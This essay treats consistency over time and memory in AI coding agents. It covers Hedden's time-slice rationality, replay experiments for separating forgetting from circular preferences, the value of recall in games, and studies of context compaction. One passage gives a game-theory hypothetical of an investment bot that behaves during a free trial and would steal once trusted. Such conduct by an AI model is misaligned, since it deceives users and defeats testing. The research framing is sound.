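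Hedden argues that no rule about consistency over time is needed to fault Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Frank looks irrational, while physicists who defend different interpretations at a conference do not, and this contrast seems to count against Hedden's view. Hedden replies that the physicists may differ because their evidence differs. Frank has the same evidence all day, so he ought to have the same belief all day.

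Forgetting is one of Hedden's main examples. Under Conditionalization, the standard rule for updating, a person who learns E should become as confident in a claim as he previously was on the assumption that E is true. Since this rule changes a person's confidence only when he learns something, a man who was certain that he ate cereal would have to stay certain after forgetting the breakfast, which Hedden thinks is absurd.

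He also uses Frank Arntzenius's story about two roads to Shangri La, in which a coin toss decides which road a traveller takes. Travellers who come by the sea have their memories replaced on arrival with memories of the mountains. A traveller who came by the mountains should therefore be only 50 per cent confident that he did, although his memory is accurate. A coding agent is in a milder version of this position whenever it reads a summary that may be wrong.

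One argument against Hedden is that anyone who violates Conditionalization can be led into a guaranteed loss. The figures in his example fit a forgetful agent. Suppose a coding agent gives a nightly test a 50 per cent chance of passing. In the evening, it would be 75 per cent confident in its fix if the test passed, because it remembers a careful trial. By morning it will have forgotten the trial, and a pass will leave it only 65 per cent confident.

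| | Test fails | Test passes, fix right | Test passes, fix wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening bets | −$5 | +$30 | −$70 |
| Morning bet | none | −$35 | +$65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The agent considers the bets fair each time, so an extra cent is enough to make it accept them, and it loses almost $5 whatever happens. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, but would both be better off if neither defected. The morning and evening agents likewise each gain by accepting the bets they are offered, whatever the other does. Two prisoners can end up worse off without either being irrational, and Hedden thinks the same is true of one agent at two different times. An argument that assumes otherwise takes for granted what it was supposed to prove.

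Circular preferences can be faulted at a single moment, although the same reply seems to weaken the money pump, which is also a series of trades over time. If someone with circular preferences must choose one of A, B and C when all three are available, he will prefer one of the other two to whichever he picks. A defender of the time-slice view can therefore excuse forgetful agents and still object to circular preferences.

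Critics of Hedden think he leaves out reasoning, which takes time. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some rules of rationality govern processes and that Hedden's arguments do not rule them out. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, argues similarly from the rules of good reasoning. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) adds a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. A defender of Hedden can accept rules like these if they are only means of reaching attitudes that are rational at each moment. Another objection is that if only present evidence counts, an agent seems free to throw evidence away. The defender can answer that destroying useful evidence is usually a bad choice at the time, because the agent can foresee needing it.

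The dispute continues. Podgorski describes Sarah Moss as explicitly sympathetic to the time-slice project, and Cassell's *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians* (2025) examines attempts to find rules for single moments that imitate the old rules, which apply over time. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* uses Hedden's view to question whether rationality requires sticking to an earlier plan, and so to question updateless decision theory.

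The two sides disagree less about forgetful agents than they seem to. A rule about processes need not condemn an agent whose reasoning someone else interrupted, and Hedden condemns an agent that keeps changing its mind while it has the same evidence. A developer who pays for the whole run also has reason to want its steps to be consistent, whether or not inconsistency makes the agent irrational. On either view, judging a reversal requires finding out what the agent knew and preferred at the time.

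### Replaying the decision

Suppose a coding agent converts a project's data files from format A to format B because the customer's program crashes on A. That step then drops out of the agent's context. Later, the agent reads a style guide that recommends A, and in some runs it converts the files back.

An experimenter can test whether forgetting is responsible by saving the state of the project just before this decision and running the agent from it repeatedly under three conditions. The agent gets the shortened context in the first, the same context plus a factual note that the customer's program crashed on format A in the second, and the full history in the third. Everything else, including the model's settings, stays the same.

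Min and colleagues used a similar design for their AppWorld replay, but with only two conditions and no added note. They explain that testing single decisions is better than comparing whole runs because an agent can succeed despite a bad summary it never had to rely on, and can fail for reasons unrelated to its summaries. They use the runs with uncompressed recent steps to measure how often the agent goes wrong anyway, not as a model of correct behaviour.

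All three conditions need new runs. If the experimenter picks a state because the agent reversed itself there, counting the original run guarantees that her data include a reversal.

Suppose the agent converts the files back in 40 of 100 runs without the note, 6 of 100 with it, and 8 of 100 with the full history. The difference between the first two figures is 34 percentage points, and its 95 per cent margin of error is

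1.96 · √(0.40 · 0.60/100 + 0.06 · 0.94/100) ≈ 0.107.

The note therefore prevents between 23 and 45 reversals per hundred runs. The results with the note and with the full history are too close to tell apart, so the note probably contains most of what the agent needed.

The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If ten runs come from each of ten saved projects, and the projects differ a lot, the true margin could be up to about three times as wide. Min and colleagues allow for this by calculating their margins from the variation between whole tasks or compaction points instead of between single actions.

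This result supports the claim that the missing fact causes most of the reversals in this situation. It doesn't show that the agent made good use of the memory it had. For that, its behaviour has to be compared with the best plan for an agent with the same shortened context. Suppose the developer checks past projects that looked the same to the agent, and finds that format B was right in 60 per cent of them. If the agent faces the decision only once, it has no use for randomness and should always keep B, which is right 60 per cent of the time. An agent that converts back in 40 per cent of runs is right only

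0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 52 per cent

of the time. So forgetting causes most of the reversals, but a better rule would have avoided them without any extra memory.

In other situations, 40 reversals in 100 would be close to ideal. The agent that can only flip a debug mode, and can't tell its two visits apart, does best by flipping half the time. If it flips 40 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 48 per cent of runs instead of 50. Similarly, an agent searching without memory may do best to repeat a failed fix 4 times in 9. A high rate of repeats or reversals counts against an agent's plan only if a different rule would have achieved a higher payoff with the same memory.

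Now suppose the agent converts the files back in 40 runs without the note and 38 with it. The difference is 2 points with a margin of 13.5, so the note could prevent as many as 15 reversals per hundred runs or cause as many as 11. The experimenter has no evidence that forgetting matters, but she hasn't ruled it out. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 730 runs per condition.

The 38 reversals do not show that the agent has circular preferences. The agent may not have taken in the note, may care little which format it uses, may choose partly at random, or may think the style guide outweighs the crash. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter has to find out what the agent wants when it has all the facts.

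### Asking for preferences directly

Revealing a cycle takes at least three formats, because an agent that sometimes prefers A to B and sometimes B to A may be indifferent or unsteady. The experimenter therefore adds a third format, C, and offers the agent a choice between each pair. Each description states everything that matters, including which programs can read the format and how much work the conversion takes. The experimenter presents each choice in a fresh context, so that the agent can't see its earlier answers, and lists each format first half the time. Letting the agent convert real files in a sandbox is better than asking what it would do, since its answers may not match its actions.

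A single round of three choices proves little. An agent that tosses a coin for each pair produces a cycle in a quarter of rounds, and one that ranks the formats A, B, C but picks the lower-ranked one in 10 per cent of its choices produces a cycle in 9 per cent of rounds.

With many rounds, a simple sum separates cycles from noise. Consider the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any ranking of the three formats makes at most two of them true. So if the agent follows some coherent ranking each time it chooses, even one that it picks at random, the probabilities of the three choices must satisfy

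P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The agent with a fixed ranking and a 10 per cent error rate also stays below the limit, with a sum of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9. The sum for the opposite cycle has the same limit.

If each of the three choices wins 80 times out of 100, the sum is 2.4, with a margin of 0.14. That is well above the limit of 2, so the agent's preferences are circular. If each wins 60 times out of 100, the sum is 1.8. The majority choices still form a circle, but an agent that switches at random between coherent rankings could produce these figures. Its preferences would be unsteady, which a developer might also want to fix, but they would not be circular at any one moment.

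The experimenter can now interpret the 38 reversals with the note in view by checking how often the agent, fully informed, chooses A over B in direct choices. If it chooses A about 38 per cent of the time, its reversals match its preferences, and the note changes little because the agent has no strong preference. If it chooses A only 5 per cent of the time, it clearly prefers B and is failing to use the note.

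| Reversals without and with the note | Fully informed choices | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 6 | coherent, clearly prefers B | forgetting |
| 40 and 6 | sum well above 2 | circular preferences, which the note partly hides |
| 40 and 38 | coherent, clearly prefers B | the agent does not use the note |
| 40 and 38 | coherent, close to even between A and B | indifference or random choice |
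| 40 and 38 | sum well above 2 | circular preferences |

Agents often fail to use information they already have. In the experiments by Sourati and colleagues, most of the repeated calls by two GPT models checked a value that was still in memory. As with the timeout, the experimenter can find out whether the agent has registered the fact by asking it whether the customer's program can read format A. The experimenter can also move the note to the end of the context, just before the decision. If the reversals then stop, the agent had overlooked the note.

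### How the tests can mislead

An agent with circular preferences may look consistent because it copies whatever choice its record contains. If the note in the replay had said "you chose format B", the agent might have kept B just because the note mentioned it. The note should therefore state facts and leave out the agent's choice. *DeLoop* followed this principle in the experiment that gave a model only the result of a call, without saying who had made it.

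Following a recorded choice isn't always just copying, since an agent that has forgotten its reasons may be right to treat the choice as evidence that they were good. To tell this from copying, the experimenter can give the agent all the relevant facts and add a record of its choice that is true in half the runs and false in the other half. An agent with all the facts learns nothing more about the formats from the record, so a coherent one should act the same in both halves. An agent is copying if it converts to A when the record falsely lists A as its choice.

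False facts test whether the agent uses its records. If the note says that the customer's program crashed on format B, when it really crashed on A, an agent that uses its records should convert the files to A. This is not a mistake, because the agent has no way to know that the note is false. If it keeps B anyway, the experimenter should doubt that the true note kept it on B before. These runs belong in a sandbox, since the agent will act on what it reads.

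Models tend to do worse with longer prompts, and research cited by Sourati and colleagues suggests that they can overlook information in the middle. The full history may therefore produce more reversals than a short note, even though it contains more information. The experimenter can pad the shorter contexts with irrelevant steps from other tasks until all three are the same length, and put the note in the same place each time.

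Accurate, relevant text can change how carefully an agent works, and irrelevant filler doesn't control for that. When Sourati and colleagues gave their agents a description of the available data, with instructions to check it, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped using tools in 73 runs and started using them in only 11. In the runs where the strongest models stopped looking at the data, their accuracy fell from 68 to 31 per cent. Of 100 answers that went from right to wrong, the description misled the agent in only 2, while the agent had stopped checking in 25. In the replay, a note about the customer's program might also make the agent stop investigating and leave the files alone, whatever the note said. A true note of equal length and detail about some other part of the project would show how much of the drop from 40 to 6 comes from this effect.

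Studying a single log more closely also can't replace the replays, because one run always fits many combinations of memory and preferences. Suppose an agent buys a second licence for $20. It may have forgotten the first and have no use for a spare, or it may remember the first and value a spare at more than $20. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the actions the agent took and 0 to everything else would even make any log look coherent. To rule out such explanations, the experimenter has to decide in advance which outcomes count, and then change what the agent knows. An agent that forgot its first licence won't buy another when told it already has one, but an agent that wants a spare still will.

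## What the agent needs to remember

The value of recall is the best payoff an agent could expect if it remembered everything it had seen and done, minus the best payoff it can expect with the memory it has. Both payoffs assume the best available plan, so the difference measures the payoff lost to forgetting and excludes any loss from bad planning.

If the absentminded driver remembered whether he had passed an intersection, he would always get home and earn 4. Without that memory, he earns an average of 4/3 under his best plan, so the value of recall is 8/3. In the search for a working fix, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, remembering one failed attempt lowers the average number of attempts from 1.8 to 1.2, a saving of 0.6. For an action that gains *b* the first time and loses *c* if the agent repeats it on a second occasion, the value of recall is *bc*/(*b* + *c*), or 8 for the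 invoice.

That last formula is always smaller than both *b* and *c*. A record of the action is therefore worth little if the action is unimportant or repeating it is harmless. Even if a repeat would be a disaster, the record can't be worth more than *b*, because an agent without it can choose never to act and lose only *b*.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) divides the two payoffs instead of subtracting them, which gives 3 for the driver. A ratio is convenient for proofs about whole classes of games, but it depends on where zero sits on the payoff scale. Adding a dollar to each of the driver's payoffs lowers the ratio to about 2.1 and leaves the difference at 8/3.

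They also separate remembering from learning something new. In one of their games, the player earns 2/3 with imperfect recall, 3/2 with perfect recall, and 2 if he can also see a chance event that the original game hid from him. Only the gain from 2/3 to 3/2 comes from recall. A forgetful coding agent should likewise be compared with one that kept its old test results, not with one that knows where the bug is.

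### When more memory does not help

Berker and colleagues prove that, for an agent acting alone, forgetting lowers the best payoff only if the tree contains chance events or the agent is absentminded. If there are no chance events, a single path leads to the best ending. If the agent also isn't absentminded, that path crosses each information set at most once, so a fixed plan can prescribe the right action at every step. For example, an agent carrying out a ten-step installation in which nothing can go wrong needs to remember only the step number.

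Chance events don't always make memory valuable, though. In the task with a faulty parser or cache, an agent with numbered calls can patch one and then the other, so remembering the first patch doesn't help. If it uses the first call to run a diagnostic and then forgets the result, it picks the right module only half the time, so recall is worth 1/2.

More memory can't lower the best payoff available to an agent acting alone, because the agent can ignore what it remembers. But it can add bad stable plans. In an example from Berker and colleagues, an agent chooses L or R twice, and always choosing L earns 1. With imperfect recall, this is the only stable plan. With perfect recall, the agent can also settle on R followed by L, which earns almost nothing. This plan also prescribes R after a first L, so changing only the first choice doesn't help. The agent has no reason to correct the choice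 after L, because it never reaches that point under the plan.

Berker and colleagues exclude such plans by considering agents that occasionally try every action, which exposes mistakes in parts of the tree the plan would otherwise avoid. Only the best plans pass this test when the agent has perfect recall, but when recall is partial, an additional memory can still introduce a worse plan that passes. So a developer who gives an agent one more record and then adjusts its behaviour in small steps can't assume the result will be better.

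When other people are involved, a better memory can leave an agent worse off, even if the agent makes the best use of it. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is considering an investment bot with a free trial. If the bot misbehaves in the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a little compensation. If it behaves, it gains access to her money and can invest it or steal it. A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over behaves both times, because misbehaving would probably get it caught in the trial, so Alice can trust it. A bot with perfect recall would behave in the trial and steal afterwards. Alice foresees this and declines the trial, which leaves both of them worse off.

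### Small records that recover the whole loss

An agent usually needs far less than perfect recall. In one example from *The Value of Recall*, a player called Lenny must choose L for the first half of a series of rounds and R for the second half. Any mistake ends the game with no payoff, and his memory resets after every round. With ten rounds, his best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time, which succeeds once in 1,024 games. A single bit indicating whether he is past the halfway point raises his success rate to 100 per cent.

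Another player, Dory, sees which of *n* equally likely options chance has picked. She must choose that option twice, but by the second choice she has forgotten which it was. She can then only guess, so her success rate is 1/*n*. A record of the option would raise it to 1, and with eight options the record takes three bits. A counter would have been enough for Lenny, but it would not help Dory, because she has forgotten what she saw, not how many choices she has made.

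The same is true of the errors in earlier examples. In each case, one yes-or-no fact recovers everything that perfect recall would add.

| Error | Smallest record that prevents it | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver takes the wrong exit | whether he has passed an intersection | earns 4/3 | earns 4 |
| Agent repeats a failed fix | whether the likelier fix has failed | 1.8 attempts | 1.2 attempts |
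| Agent abandons a well-tested library, or keeps a poorly tested one | whether it chose after a trial or a forum post | right 70% of the time | right 72.5% of the time |
| Agent removes its own useful edit | whether it made the edit | right 61% of the time | right 72% of the time |
| Agent pays an invoice twice, or never | whether it has paid | earns 2 | earns 10 |

To avoid repeating failed attempts, an agent needs to know what it has ruled out. Suppose it has ten candidate fixes, with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and a reliable test. It needs about 5.5 attempts on average without memory and 1.9 with it. A mark showing that the likeliest fix has failed lowers the average to 3.4, more than half of the possible reduction. A count of failed attempts gives the full reduction if the agent tries the fixes in a fixed order. If it instead chooses each fix based on what it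 observes, it needs a list of failures. The list should include the conditions of each failure, because a fix that failed on a busy server may be worth trying again.

The agent needs to remember its reasons and their strength to avoid unwarranted reversals. In the library example, the words "after a trial on sample files" are enough. A confidence score of 80 per cent alone would also work until the customer changed the file format, when the agent couldn't tell that its old evidence no longer applied.

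For side effects such as payments, the record is a completion mark. If the agent writes the mark before paying, a crash can leave a mark for a payment that never happened, while writing it afterwards can leave a payment with no mark. It is safer to record "started" with the idempotency key before sending the request, and "done" after the service confirms it. An agent that finds only "started" can resend the request with the same key.

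Choosing the records is easy in these examples because each has only one or two information sets. Berker and colleagues prove that, in general, deciding which information sets to split is NP-hard when the number of splits is limited. This is true even with a device that instantly gives the best payoff for any proposed choice, so developers have to rely on experiments.

### Improving the summary

The rest depends on whether a real model keeps the right records and acts on them. Min and colleagues' method, TRACE, uses paired replay to improve the record. It rewrites the instructions for writing summaries without changing the agent or the summariser.

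They picked 12 compaction points at which agents had run into errors, and had the summariser write three summaries for each. They then ran the agent from the same state with each summary and with the uncompacted context, and counted how many more blocked or repeated actions each summary caused. They gave a language model the best and worst summary from each point, and it proposed five new sets of instructions. They tried all five on separate tasks, running each task twice, and kept the set with which the agent solved the most tasks both times.

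On the AppWorld tasks, MiniMax-M3 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time with OpenClaw's instructions, 77.1 per cent with the new ones and 85.7 per cent with the full history. Kimi-K2.7-Code improved far more, from 46.1 to 84.5 per cent, although the team had developed the new instructions with MiniMax-M3. That is slightly above the 82.7 per cent Kimi-K2.7-Code achieved with its full history, but the difference could easily be chance. The team calls these results preliminary, and they come from a single benchmark.

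TRACE looks only for blocked and repeated actions, so it can miss a summary that leads the agent to do the wrong thing without causing either. Two members of the team, Min and Chen, later studied this kind of failure in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026). They collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps. A summariser given such a prompt has to add its own plans to the record of what happened, and the agent can't tell the two apart afterwards.

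They examined 26,881 entries in summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with OpenClaw's prompt. An automatic judge looked for support for each entry in the apps' outputs or the previous summary. It found no support for 3 per cent of exact identifiers, such as names and account numbers, but also none for 68 per cent of open to-do items and 86 per cent of pending user requests. The judge was strict, so these figures are upper bounds on the share of unsupported entries. The summariser mostly invented unsupported entries anew at each compaction instead of copying them from the previous summary.

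Min and Chen then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent had carried out a specific entry in its summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any output, and another 3 contradicted the outputs. Language models did the annotation, following a written protocol. In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log has a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed the meditation answer to no. But the summariser turned the request into a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line.

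This looks very different from *Slipstream*, where most summary failures were omissions. The tasks may explain much of the difference. Agents in AppWorld can look up most lost facts again, so omissions do less damage there, but an agent given a false instruction has no reason to look anything up.

Min and Chen's remedy also changes only the record. After each compaction, the judge estimates the probability that each entry has a source, and a program deletes the entries with estimates below 50 per cent. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs.

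| Agent and benchmark | Original summary | Pruned summary | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 64.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M3, AppWorld | 55.4% | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OfficeBench | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| MiniMax-M3, OfficeBench | 74.7% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

Min and Chen used 95 OfficeBench tasks, so the gain in the last row amounts to two tasks. Average success fell by a point in that row and rose in the other three. The judge costs less than a fifth of a cent per task. Using the summariser as its own judge was less reliable and did worse than no pruning in three of the four settings.

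Pruning tests where an entry came from, not whether it is true. Min and Chen found that 90.6 per cent of unsupported entries were correct, against 92.2 per cent of supported ones, so most of what the program deletes is accurate. The agent can manage without these entries because the user's instruction stays in the context and can be read again. But in one task the program removed a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered this restriction from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed two of its three runs.

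An agent deciding whether to reverse earlier work could also lose some of the reasons for it. A reason the agent worked out for itself may not be traceable to any output, so pruning can remove it. Reasons based on a test result are likely to survive, and these are often the ones worth keeping.

### Training the agent to use its record

Keeping a fact in the context does not ensure that the model will use it. In CodeGym, for example, ledgers failed to stop loops. Chen and colleagues therefore designed DeLoop to change how the agent acts on its history. Whenever an agent repeats a call and gets the same result, DeLoop treats the repeated call as a bad example and the first later action that breaks the loop as a good one. In the server task, the repeated search is the bad example and marking the server as visited is the good one. The model then learns to prefer the good action given the same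 history. This training needs no correct answers and works even if the run fails.

After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped far less, but its success rate with summaries rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent, still below the 31.7 per cent the untrained model achieved with its full history. For this model, avoiding loops didn't make up for the information that compaction removed. Larger models gained more. Qwen3-32B's loop rate fell from 38.5 to 12.9 per cent, and its success rate rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

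The training treats every exact repeat as a mistake, including the often sensible calls that an agent makes to recover a result it has lost. Success didn't fall on average, so this can't have done much harm in CodeGym, but the method could do more harm in tasks where agents need to look things up again.

Other teams train the summaries and the actions together. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first measured how much the summaries alone affect an agent's performance. They had GLM-4.7-Flash fix software bugs and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. It fixed 49.0 per cent of the bugs with the worst of three summarisers and 55.5 per cent with the best.

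They then trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to success. Every action and summary in a run received credit based on whether the run solved its task. For comparison, they also trained models whose summaries received no credit. All the results below are with compaction, and the bug-fixing figures come from 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks.

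| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash: bugs | GLM-4.7-Flash: command line | GLM-4.5-Air: bugs | GLM-4.5-Air: command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Actions only | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Actions and summaries | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Most of the gain on the bug tasks came from learning to act on summaries, while nearly all of the gain on the command-line tasks came from learning to write them. This split is approximate because the same model writes the summaries and acts on them, so training how it acts also affects how it writes.

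Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.7-Flash without compaction. After this training, it fixed 52.5 per cent of the bugs when it worked without compaction but only 48.2 per cent with it, less than the untrained model fixed with summaries. So an agent that will work from summaries should probably be trained with them.

Success at the end of a long run says little about the quality of any one summary, since many later actions also affect the result. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct test, which is whether the agent behaves after a compaction as it would have with its earlier context. It compares the probability of each word the agent writes under the two contexts. A summary earns more credit if the probabilities stay close, which improves the summaries the agent writes. The agent also learns to choose words that the earlier context would have made more likely, which improves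 how it uses those summaries.

They tested the two signals on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | Research questions | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Plus the signal for summaries | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Plus the signal for actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| Plus both | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Task success only, with a long context and no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

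Neither signal helped much alone, but together they recovered most of the loss from compaction on the research questions and about half of it on the bugs. The method is limited because Jiang and colleagues use the agent's behaviour before compaction as the standard. If the agent would have looped with its earlier context, a faithful summary should preserve the loop.

### What a record costs

A fuller record takes up context that compaction was meant to free. In CompactionRL, summaries grew longer and more detailed during training when they received credit, and shorter when they didn't. But a better record need not be longer. With both of RECAP's signals, the average summary shrank from 1,146 to 709 tokens on the research questions and stayed at about 1,000 on the bugs.

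Compaction can also fail to reduce total token use. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna used 16 per cent more tokens per task with OpenClaw's summaries than with its full history, because it took more steps. Pruning the summaries cut the excess to 7 per cent. In Min and Chen's other three settings, agents with pruned summaries used 12 to 46 per cent fewer tokens than agents with full histories.

Errors in a summary can do more harm than its length. Once a summary has replaced the history, the next summariser has nothing older to check it against. Min and Chen's judge accepts the previous summary as a source, so a false entry that gets through once counts as supported from then on. True entries can also be lost. If each compaction has a 3 per cent chance of losing or garbling a fact, the fact has only a 74 per cent chance of surviving ten.

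An agent can allow for such faults if it knows how common they are. Suppose compaction loses the mark for a paid invoice one time in ten. An agent that always pays when it sees no mark earns 6 on average, compared with 10 if its record were perfect. Paying with probability 5/7 instead raises the average to about 7.1. If compaction loses the mark one time in five, always paying when there is no mark earns only 2, which is the most an agent could earn with no record at all. Paying with the best probability for that error rate still earns 5.6.

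The developer can store facts this small outside the summary, so that keeping them doesn't depend on a summariser's judgement. A program can write the completion mark when the service confirms the payment, and copy it word for word into every new context. It can do the same with a list of failed fixes or the name of the test that justified a decision.
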